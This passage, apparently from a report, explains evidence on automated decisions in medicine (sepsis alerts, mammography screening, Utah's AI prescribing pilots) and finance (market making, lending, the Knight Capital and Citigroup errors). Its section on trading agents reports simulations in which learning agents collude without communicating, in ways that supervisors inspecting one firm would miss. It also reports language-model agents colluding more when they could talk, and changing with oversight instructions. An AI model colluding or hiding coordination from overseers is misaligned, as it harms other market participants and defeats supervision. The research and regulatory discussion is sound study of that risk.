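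In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert came. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest, by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this rare prospective evidence of a benefit. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review from 2025, correctly describes the research as a cohort study. The October commentary calls it a trial, but patients were not randomly assigned to a prompt or a slow response.

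The patients whose alerts staff confirm quickly may differ from the others. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect on whether patients die. A thousand patients have clear symptoms and a 10 per cent risk of dying, and another thousand have confusing symptoms and a 20 per cent risk. Staff quickly confirm 70 per cent of the clear cases and 40 per cent of the confusing ones.

| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
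|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 700 | 400 | 150 | 13.6% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 300 | 600 | 150 | 16.7% |

The prompt group does 3 points better even though promptness had no effect on any patient. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness and other recorded differences, so a bias like this would have to come from something unrecorded, such as how typical the symptoms looked or how busy the ward was. The bias could also run the other way, if staff hurry to the patients who look worst. Even if prompt confirmation does help patients, the study cannot show whether the TREWS software does, because every patient in the comparison had it.

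Randomised trials can answer that question, and there are a few. The 2025 review reports that in a single Thai hospital, 68 per cent of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, against about 60 per cent under usual care. In a trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested Epic's first model in a Cleveland emergency department. They sent its alerts to the doctors and also to a pharmacist, who could help get the drugs to patients sooner. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, even though the model had a poor record elsewhere.

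The largest trial tested a simple electronic alert rather than machine learning. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on the alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in random order. It went off when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15 per cent lower with the alert, in relative terms and after adjustment. None of the machine-learning models has evidence this good that it saves lives. But the wards had no electronic screening before the trial, so it provides little evidence of what a better model would add where a simple alert already exists.

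*Transforming sepsis management* reports that in a pilot, COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis model that also uses information a language model extracts from the patient's record, caught 68–72 per cent of sepsis cases, and 32–36 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures are promising but come from a small early test.

### Emergency calls and stroke teams

A person in cardiac arrest can die within minutes, and the first professional who can help is the dispatcher who takes the call. If the dispatcher recognises the arrest, they can talk the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is coming. Callers are frightened, and they often say the patient is breathing because gasping can look like breathing.

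In Copenhagen, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested software that checked emergency calls for patterns typical of cardiac arrest. On its own, the software recognised 85 per cent of arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers without it, but it also raised many more false alarms. In the trial, published in 2021, it monitored about 169,000 calls and flagged 5,242. Dispatchers saw a warning for a random half of the flagged calls.

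Of the flagged calls, 654 were cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) with the warning and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Plausible results range from slightly worse recognition with the warning to recognition of about 97 per cent, so a useful benefit is still possible.

The warnings had little room to improve recognition of cardiac arrests, because dispatchers were already listening to the same calls. Without any warning, they missed only 32 of the 336 arrests that the software had flagged. Seven of every eight warnings were also false, which gave dispatchers good reason to trust their own judgment. Speech recognition has improved greatly since the trial, which ran in 2018 and 2019, and a current model would probably raise fewer false alarms, but dispatchers would still usually recognize an arrest without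 its help.

Stroke treatment has a different bottleneck. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a specialist can often remove it through a thin tube inserted into an artery at the groin, but first someone has to see the blockage on a scan and assemble a team. Traditionally, the news travels by phone from the radiologist to a stroke doctor, then to the specialist who removes the clot, and then to the nurses and anaesthetist.

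Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested software that looks for such blockages as soon as the scan finishes and alerts the whole team on their phones. Four Houston-area hospitals switched it on at different times, in random order, so each hospital supplied patients from before and after. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arriving at the hospital to starting the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes, from a median of about 100 minutes.

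Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to open and read a scan, and three phone calls follow, one after another, each taking four minutes. The last person hears after 22 minutes. If everyone instead gets a message after two minutes, the specialist can look at the scan while the nurses prepare the room. People still make every clinical decision, but they no longer wait for each other before starting, so the total delay is closer to the longest single delay than to the sum of the delays.

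| | Copenhagen | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the alert | One person, who was already on the call | Everyone the treatment needed |
| What the recipients knew beforehand | Usually the right answer | Often nothing yet |
| Step that the alert removed | None | A series of phone calls |
| Measured result | No significant gain in recognition | 11.2 minutes saved |

The two trials are hard to compare because they studied different illnesses and measured different things. The Houston trial also tested the image analysis and the messaging together, so it could not separate their effects. A radiographer who sent a group message after every suspicious scan might have saved much of the same time. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. Their odds of living independently afterwards were 1.3 times as high with the system, with a plausible range from 0.42 to 4. A benefit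 is likely, since other research has shown fairly conclusively that faster clot removal preserves brain function.

Software might also remove steps in ambulance work. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about their work between the first call and the hospital. Information passes from dispatcher to crew to emergency department through crowded radio channels and record systems that often don't connect. The clinicians saw uses for AI in triage and coordination, but worried that it would be unreliable, reduce their professional freedom, and give them another device to attend to at a chaotic scene. These are opinions about future tools, not results from using them, but they fit the Copenhagen finding that an extra warning doesn't necessarily help.

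### Mammography screening

Screening shows how software can redistribute a large amount of skilled work. It does not test fast decisions, because a mammogram can usually wait a few days for a reading.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women between 2021 and 2022, randomly assigned half of them to a different arrangement, in which software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

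| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the results in the first four rows. The software cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. A radiologist still read every image, and the only decision the software made on its own was whether a second radiologist should read it too.

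Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one, and include many of the fast-growing tumours that matter most. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio of 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18, is enough to conclude that screening with the software is not meaningfully worse, but not that it is better.

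Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval before the next round. Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next round would have caught anyway or that would never have caused trouble. Later rounds should help to show how many were of each kind, since finding cancers early should leave fewer to find next time. The trial has not shown any effect on deaths.

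The saving also depends on current practice. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. The saving also assumes that radiologists stay as good as they were, which is not certain. Colonoscopy specialists in Poland found fewer growths when working without AI after they had become used to it.

### Diagnosing eye disease without a clinician

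Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment works well, so people with diabetes should have regular eye examinations, but many don't. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to diagnose this condition without a clinician reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both retinas. The software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year.

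Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues tested it on 900 patients in primary care. It correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without. If 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, about the proportion in the trial, the software finds 209 and misses 31. It also refers 71 people who don't have the disease. Of the 720 it clears, about 4 per cent have the disease.

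No clinician looks for those 31 errors. This is more acceptable than it would be in sepsis because the disease usually progresses over years, so next year's test will often catch a miss in time, and because many patients would otherwise have no examination. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22 per cent of the others had an eye examination within six months. The trial measured completed examinations rather than eyesight, and the benefit still depends heavily on whether patients go to the specialist when the software refers them.

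Paying for such tests has been difficult because American insurers mostly pay for a clinician's time. In July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, starting in 2027. Retinal AI would be among the first 21 entries, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Prescribing in Utah

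An eye diagnosis leads to a referral to a specialist, who decides on treatment. Utah is testing software that could itself prescribe treatment. State law allows officials to suspend some rules for a company trying out an AI service. Under a January 2026 agreement, the company Doctronic uses an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written.

A patient proves their identity and names the drug. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The list of eligible drugs contains about 190 medicines.

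KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* describes the pilot's three planned phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the doctor can review it soon afterwards. In the third, a doctor checks only a random sample. The pilot therefore starts with a human in the loop but is meant to end with looser oversight than having a human on the loop, since nobody watches most of the decisions.

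Doctronic is still in the first phase. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). Headlines about AI that prescribes "without a doctor" have therefore been wrong about Doctronic so far.

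The state published results after five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises as percentages. For every 1,000 requests they work out as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720. The reviewing doctor agreed in 655 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 65.
- The AI passed 280 to a doctor. The doctor thought this appropriate in 193 and too cautious in 87.

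In the third phase, most of those 65 prescriptions would go out without the information the doctor wanted. That doesn't by itself make them dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's page on the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and the worst disagreement carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes later.

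Another reason agreement between doctor and machine is weak evidence of safety here is that the doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, both may approve the renewal, just as reviewers who rely on the same database entry tend to make the same mistakes.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges gaps in that information in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but not blood tests, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses or a hospital's note that the patient should stop the drug. The office concedes that these matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

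Its defence is that ordinary care often falls short too. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Patients who run out of medicine also come to harm. The office decided not to require access to full health records, partly because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no regular doctor and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, or offer them a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse.

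The comparison with existing practice is fair, but it is with the weaker parts of that practice. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it took effect, and argued that a renewal is also an occasion to reassess the patient (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials kept the pilot going because doctors were still reviewing every request. The May memorandum accepted some of the clinical criticism. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding set questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners, with any worrying answer going to a doctor. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

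On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, one of which allows first-time prescriptions. In that pilot, an app from Nolla Health scores acne from photographs of the face and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and doctors review them weekly. After that, doctors check at least 10 per cent once a month. Holland & Knight write that, to advance, the app must never miss a reason to send the patient to a doctor and must agree with the doctors at least 95 per cent of the time, a threshold that Doctronic's 91 per cent would not meet.

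A hundred patients are too few to test reliably whether an app reaches 95 per cent agreement. An app whose true rate is 92 per cent would still reach 95 or more out of 100 about 18 per cent of the time. The monthly check can also miss mistakes. If the app writes 500 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a random 10 per cent sample contains one of them on average, and in about a third of months it contains none. Even when a doctor finds a mistake, the patient may have been using the cream for weeks. With acne creams the likely result is sore, peeling skin, so the state can probably accept finding mistakes this late. But Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, and a mistake with those could cause fatal bleeding within a month.

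## Trading, payments and credit

A doctor in Utah still approves every renewal the chatbot recommends, but nobody approves individual price quotes on a stock exchange any more, because one firm may change thousands of them in a second. People decide beforehand what the software may trade and how much, and step in when something looks wrong. Banks have made a similar change for card payments, and so have lenders for many loans.

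### How market makers' work passed to software

A market maker is a dealer who offers to buy and sell the same asset all day, and earns the gap, or spread, between the two prices. Until electronic trading took over, a person did this on an exchange floor or by telephone. The dealer followed the news and the prices of similar shares, and lowered both prices after buying too much. The dealer also considered who wanted to trade. A pension fund that needs cash is fairly safe to trade with, but a broker whose clients tend to buy just before good news is not.

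In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed how the risk of trading with someone better informed determines the spread. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £10.10 or £9.90. A fraction α of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. Informed traders buy only if the share is worth £10.10, so when someone wants to buy, the chance of the higher value rises from 1/2 to (1 + α)/2. A dealer who wants to break even must therefore charge

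£10 + α × 10p

and, by the same reasoning, pay £10 − α × 10p. If a fifth of traders are informed, the spread is 4p. If three-fifths are, it is 12p, and a dealer who kept the old quotes would lose an average of 4p on every share traded.

Market-making software predicts both the short-term price and the risk that the next trader is better informed. Its usual inputs are the balance of waiting orders to buy and sell, recent trades, and price movements in related assets. The software also measures how prices moved after similar trades in the past, since a price that keeps rising after the firm sells suggests that the buyers knew something. It then repeats a short routine:

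1. Estimate a fair price for the next few seconds or less.
2. Move both quotes down if the firm holds too many shares, or up if it holds too few.
3. Set the spread wide enough to cover the expected loss to informed traders.
4. Cancel and replace the quotes when any of these estimates changes, and withdraw them if the risk is too high or the data look faulty.

Slow cancellation loses money in speed races, while withdrawal by many firms at once helped empty the market in the 2010 crash.

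Traders now choose which assets to cover and how much risk to take, and may widen spreads before a major announcement. Researchers refit the models. Risk officers, who should be independent of the traders, limit the size of orders, positions and losses, and can disconnect a program. One trader may be responsible for hundreds of stocks, and so may notice a fault mainly when a total looks odd.

### Fraud checks while the customer waits

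In the 1970s, shop staff looked up card numbers in printed lists of stolen cards and telephoned for approval of large purchases. Today the request goes electronically to the bank that issued the card, and the bank must answer within a few seconds. The fraud model has only a fraction of that time to estimate the probability p that the payment is fraudulent, using details such as the amount, the place, the type of shop and the customer's recent payments.

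The best threshold depends on the size of the payment. The formula for ward alerts applies here too, but a miss now loses the full payment, A, so the threshold is c/(c + A), where c is the cost to the bank of turning away an honest customer. If c is £10, a figure invented for illustration, the threshold is 20 per cent for a £40 payment and 1 per cent for a £990 payment.

Banks can also ask the customer to confirm a suspicious payment on their phone, which puts the customer in the loop. This works well against stolen cards but badly when a swindler has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer will confirm the payment.

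Fraud analysts investigate flagged payments afterwards, talk to customers, and write temporary rules when a new type of fraud appears. Victims complain about frauds that the bank let through, but when the bank declines a payment, there is often no proof of whether it was fraudulent. A model can therefore keep refusing a certain kind of honest customer without generating the data that would correct it. To collect that data, some lenders and banks approve a small random sample of cases that the model would refuse, and accept the losses.

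### A randomised test of automated lending

An underwriter decides whether to make a loan and on what terms. Dealers arrange about 90 per cent of American car loans, according to Khoei's *When Models Fail* (2025). The dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders. Each lender obtains a credit report, calculates a score and places the applicant in a risk tier, which largely determines the interest rate.

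A loan application leaves enough time for either a person or a machine to decide, so a lender can compare the two directly. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report such a comparison at one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications, half to the machine and half to human underwriters. These applications led to about 140,000 loans.

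The machine's loans earned a profit of 29.1 per cent, against 26.4 per cent for the human underwriters' loans, a relative improvement of 10.2 per cent. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8 per cent. Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher. The result therefore shows that automation was better for this lender, but not necessarily for its customers. The system is over a decade old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

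People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on risky and complicated ones, where many would have expected human discretion to help most. Jansen and colleagues attribute part of this gap to a rule that underwriters needed an exception, and had to charge more, for loans above 125 per cent of the car's value. Just below that limit, human underwriters took on riskier borrowers at lower interest rates than the machine did. After three years, the default rate in this narrow band was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the humans'.

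Underwriters were competing with other lenders for the dealers' business, and a cheap loan just under the threshold helped them win deals. Some of the machine's advantage therefore probably came from the absence of this pressure rather than from better prediction. A lender could have achieved that part of the improvement by changing how it rewarded its staff.

The comparison also took place in fairly stable conditions. Khoei studied what happened when the COVID-19 pandemic made past data less useful. Lenders had not randomly assigned loans to automated or human review, so she compared borrowers just above and just below the credit scores at which lenders abruptly began to automate more of their decisions. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, the automated loans did worse. Human underwriters had made smaller and shorter loans, and she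 suggests that they gave less weight to credit scores that payment holidays had inflated.

This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment because interest rates on the automated loans also rose, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. But the explanation is plausible, and a second comparison, between fully automated lenders and those that also used people, supports it. Lenders with human underwriters sent them only modestly more cases, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. A few underwriters kept for emergencies may therefore be unable to take over when the model fails.

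### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an automatic stop

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of US share trading in 2011 and 2012. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the router led to losses of more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

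The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers.

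When trading began, the switch activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. With no working counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold but did not own.

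| Layer | Why it did not stop the loss |
|---|---|
| Check of the new code | Knight did not require a second technician to look at the servers |
| Error messages | The system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, but they did not treat these as alerts |
| Price limit | It did not cover these orders, which customers had placed before the opening |
| Position limit | The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, with no link to the router |
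| Risk screen | It lagged, displayed no limits and gave no alarm; senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly find the source |
| Emergency repair | Staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too |

No automatic control stopped the orders. Knight eventually did, though the SEC does not identify which action worked. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit within the first second. That limit might have been too tight to enforce, because the account also collected trades from other sources. But at that rate, even an automatic stop at $100 million would have taken effect after about 41 seconds.

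The attempted repair shows why looking for the cause was a poor first response. Knight undid the new release, which spread the fault while the firm was making roughly 1,500 trades a second. Undoing a release is normally sensible, and would have worked if the new code had been at fault. Someone with the authority to disconnect the router could have done so without a diagnosis, but Knight had no rule for when to use that authority.

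Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data caused one of its trading desks to issue false quotes, which cost it nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and a missing limit

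Citigroup's error started with a trader at its London-based subsidiary. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's financial regulators, describes what happened next.

The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit cost over $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have displayed this total. A data feed had failed, so the program used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

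At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The most useful warning, about the size of the whole basket, gave no amount because of the same data failure. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden with one click, and clicked "OK" on a final box that did show the remaining total, about $196 billion.

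| Stage | Amount removed | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits on each order, which the trader could not override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Automatic controls had blocked or suspended more than 90 per cent of the basket by value. The selling algorithm also limited the damage, because it was designed to spread the sale over the whole day. In just under 14 minutes, it sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received. But even that was a lot for a quiet morning, and an index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes.

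The staff monitoring trades did not stop the sale. Because of staff leave, the usual monitoring desk had handed over at 08:48 to a team that normally watched clients' orders. That team received 284 alerts about very large orders, as well as notices of the suspensions, and escalated none of them. It telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team, whose software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

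The trader found the mistake at 09:07 on a risk screen. The trader expected the desk to own about $1.1 billion more than it owed, but the screen showed it $800 million short, with the shortfall growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the sale at 09:10:30. The monitoring teams had more alerts than the trader, but only the trader knew what the total was supposed to be.

A limit on the whole basket would have stopped the sale before it began. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank never added one in London. London had a limit of $2 billion for each order, so the 349 orders in the basket could together have reached $698 billion. The bank had also loosened a control that suspended trading when a share's price moved too far. It raised the trigger from 5 to 15 per cent at the start of the pandemic and did not review it until after the error.

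Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a $4 billion basket limit in London. This would catch a repeat of the same mistake, but the limit is 69 times the intended sale, so an order with one extra zero would still get through. The error cost the bank $48 million in trading losses. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, the banking supervisor, fined it a further £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

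### Agents that learn not to compete

Knight's router ran fixed code, and Citigroup's algorithm carried out the order it received. Some newer trading programs use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that have earned more. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) finds, using only simulations, that such programs can learn to make the profits of a cartel without communicating.

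In their simulated market, several speculators know an asset's true value before its price reflects it. A speculator who buys heavily pushes the price towards that value, which reduces everyone's profit. They would all earn more if everyone traded cautiously, but each would earn still more by trading boldly while the others stayed cautious. Suppose two speculators each earn 8 when both are cautious and 5 when both are bold, while a lone bold trader earns 10. With these invented figures, competition should lead both to trade boldly and earn 5.

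Dou and his co-authors identify two ways in which agents avoid this. One is *punishment*. Suppose bold trading today leads to bold trading by everyone from then on, and a speculator values next period's profit at ρ times this period's. Caution then pays if

8/(1 − ρ) ≥ 10 + 5ρ/(1 − ρ),

which simplifies to ρ ≥ 0.4. The simulated agents can't observe each other's trades, but they can use the last price. When it strays far from its usual level, they start trading boldly and all earn less. They learn this pattern only if there is little random trading to obscure the price signal, and if many other investors do not react to new information.

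The other is a *learning error*, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An agent keeps an estimate Q of what each strategy earns. Leaving out future profits, it updates the estimate after each trade by

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × latest profit,

where α here measures how quickly the agent forgets. Suppose bold trading earns either 30 or −10, with equal chances, and caution always earns 8. Bold trading is better on average, at 10. If α is 0.5 and the estimate for bold trading starts at 10, one bad result cuts it to 0. The agent switches to caution, and because it experiments less and less over time, it may never discover that the estimate was wrong. A good result would have raised the estimate to 20, but then the agent would have continued until a bad one cut it to 5. With α at 0.05, it would take three bad results in a row from the start to make the agent switch.

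An agent can thus abandon a strategy after bad luck, whereas good luck only prolongs its use. When every agent abandons bold trading this way, they all earn more than they would by competing.

A supervisor who inspects one firm at a time would probably miss either form of collusion. The firm's records would contain no messages to rivals and no instruction to cooperate, and its program would look prudent when tested alone. To detect collusion, the supervisor would have to compare several firms' profits with those expected under competition, or run their agents together in a test market. The remedy would also depend on the cause, because more random trading makes punishment harder to sustain but makes the learning error worse. Two of the economists say in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that regulators should examine how agents interact and how concentrated the technology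 and data are.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real markets. The agents use a simple learning method, and in the main experiments they all run the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and think identical algorithms help agents collude but are not essential.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and these agents have none. He has a point about the word, and it matters legally because cartel law usually depends on an agreement. But in the simulations, prices still become less informative and trading becomes harder for everyone else.

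Agents may also not have time to learn such behaviour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulates two firms that set product prices and finds that newer algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the agents learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. Fifty thousand periods would take 137 years if prices changed daily, but about 14 hours if they changed every second. However, demand in Frick's simulations never changes, while a real share market may change a good deal in 14 hours.

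Agents built on language models can also communicate directly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, describes simulated auctions in which sellers' agents colluded more when they could talk to each other. Their tendency to collude varied between models and changed with instructions about oversight or urgency.

### What regulators say about agents acting alike

Regulators have worried more about agents selling at the same time than about collusion. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and make a period of stress worse. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from major economies, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI and lacked good data.

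Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She also said that investors so far used AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study herding by agents, and is considering whether markets need new kill switches or trading halts. Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

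The summary of the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still described the increased risk from advanced AI as one of cyberattacks and disrupted operations. Trading agents got more attention in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said they could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The committee also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information in its own November assessment, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

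Suppose 20 firms each use a model that has a 5 per cent chance of selling by mistake on a given day. If the models err independently, the chance that ten or more firms sell by mistake on the same day is about 1 in 90 million. If all 20 firms use the same model and it always errs for all of them at once, the chance is 1 in 20. Each firm's error rate is 5 per cent in both cases, so a supervisor who checked only that rate could not tell which case applied. Real firms fall between these extremes, because even firms with the same model give it different data and goals.

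As reported, none of these warnings includes a market disruption that investigators have traced to AI agents or to similar models acting alike, and no such finding seems to have been public by late November 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a disruption would be difficult to trace. Exchange records show who traded, what and when, but investigators would also need to know which model each firm was using at the time, including its version and instructions.

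## Dividing cases between people and machines

The car lender that tested automated underwriting gave each application wholly to the machine or wholly to a person. Many organisations instead let software suggest an answer and have a person review it. The reviewer can catch the software's mistakes but can also overturn its correct answers, so the team may do worse than the software alone.

### When a team beats its better member

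Whenever a person reviews a machine's answers,

team accuracy = machine accuracy + machine errors corrected − correct answers overturned,

with each term as a share of all cases. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 errors but overturns 60 of its correct answers. The team gets 900 + 40 − 60 = 880, which is 20 fewer than if the reviewer had approved everything unread. If the reviewer alone would have got 850, the team beats the person but loses to the machine.

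The identity is only bookkeeping, but it leads to a useful test. Let the machine be right in a share *a* of cases, and let the reviewer correct a share *r* of its errors and overturn a share *o* of its correct answers. Review raises accuracy only if

r/o > a/(1 − a).

To improve on a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The reviewer above is only six times as likely. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre machine can therefore worsen those of a good one while reviewing in the same way.

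In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove when a human-machine team outperforms both of its members. They assume that the team adopts any answer on which the person and machine agree. The team then outperforms both if and only if, in cases where they disagree, the person is right more often than not when the team sides with the person, and the machine is right more often than not when the team sides with the machine. They checked this against seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Results for two of the studies are shown below, beside the invented example.

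| | Invented example | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,242 of 1,548 (80%) | 7,715 of 10,580 (73%) |
| Machine errors corrected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Correct answers overturned | 60 of 900 (7%) | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |
| Team right | 880 (88%) | 1,196 (77%) | 8,490 (80%) |

The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected a larger share of the machine's errors than the endoscopists did. They were still less accurate than the machine because they overturned a fifth of its correct answers.

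The team beat its better member in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. That explanation fits the knee scans poorly. The machine was wrong in 20 per cent of cases, but the radiologists overruled it in 29 per cent, often when it was right. Five of the seven studies also used simulated AI, which clinicians may treat differently from a tool they know.

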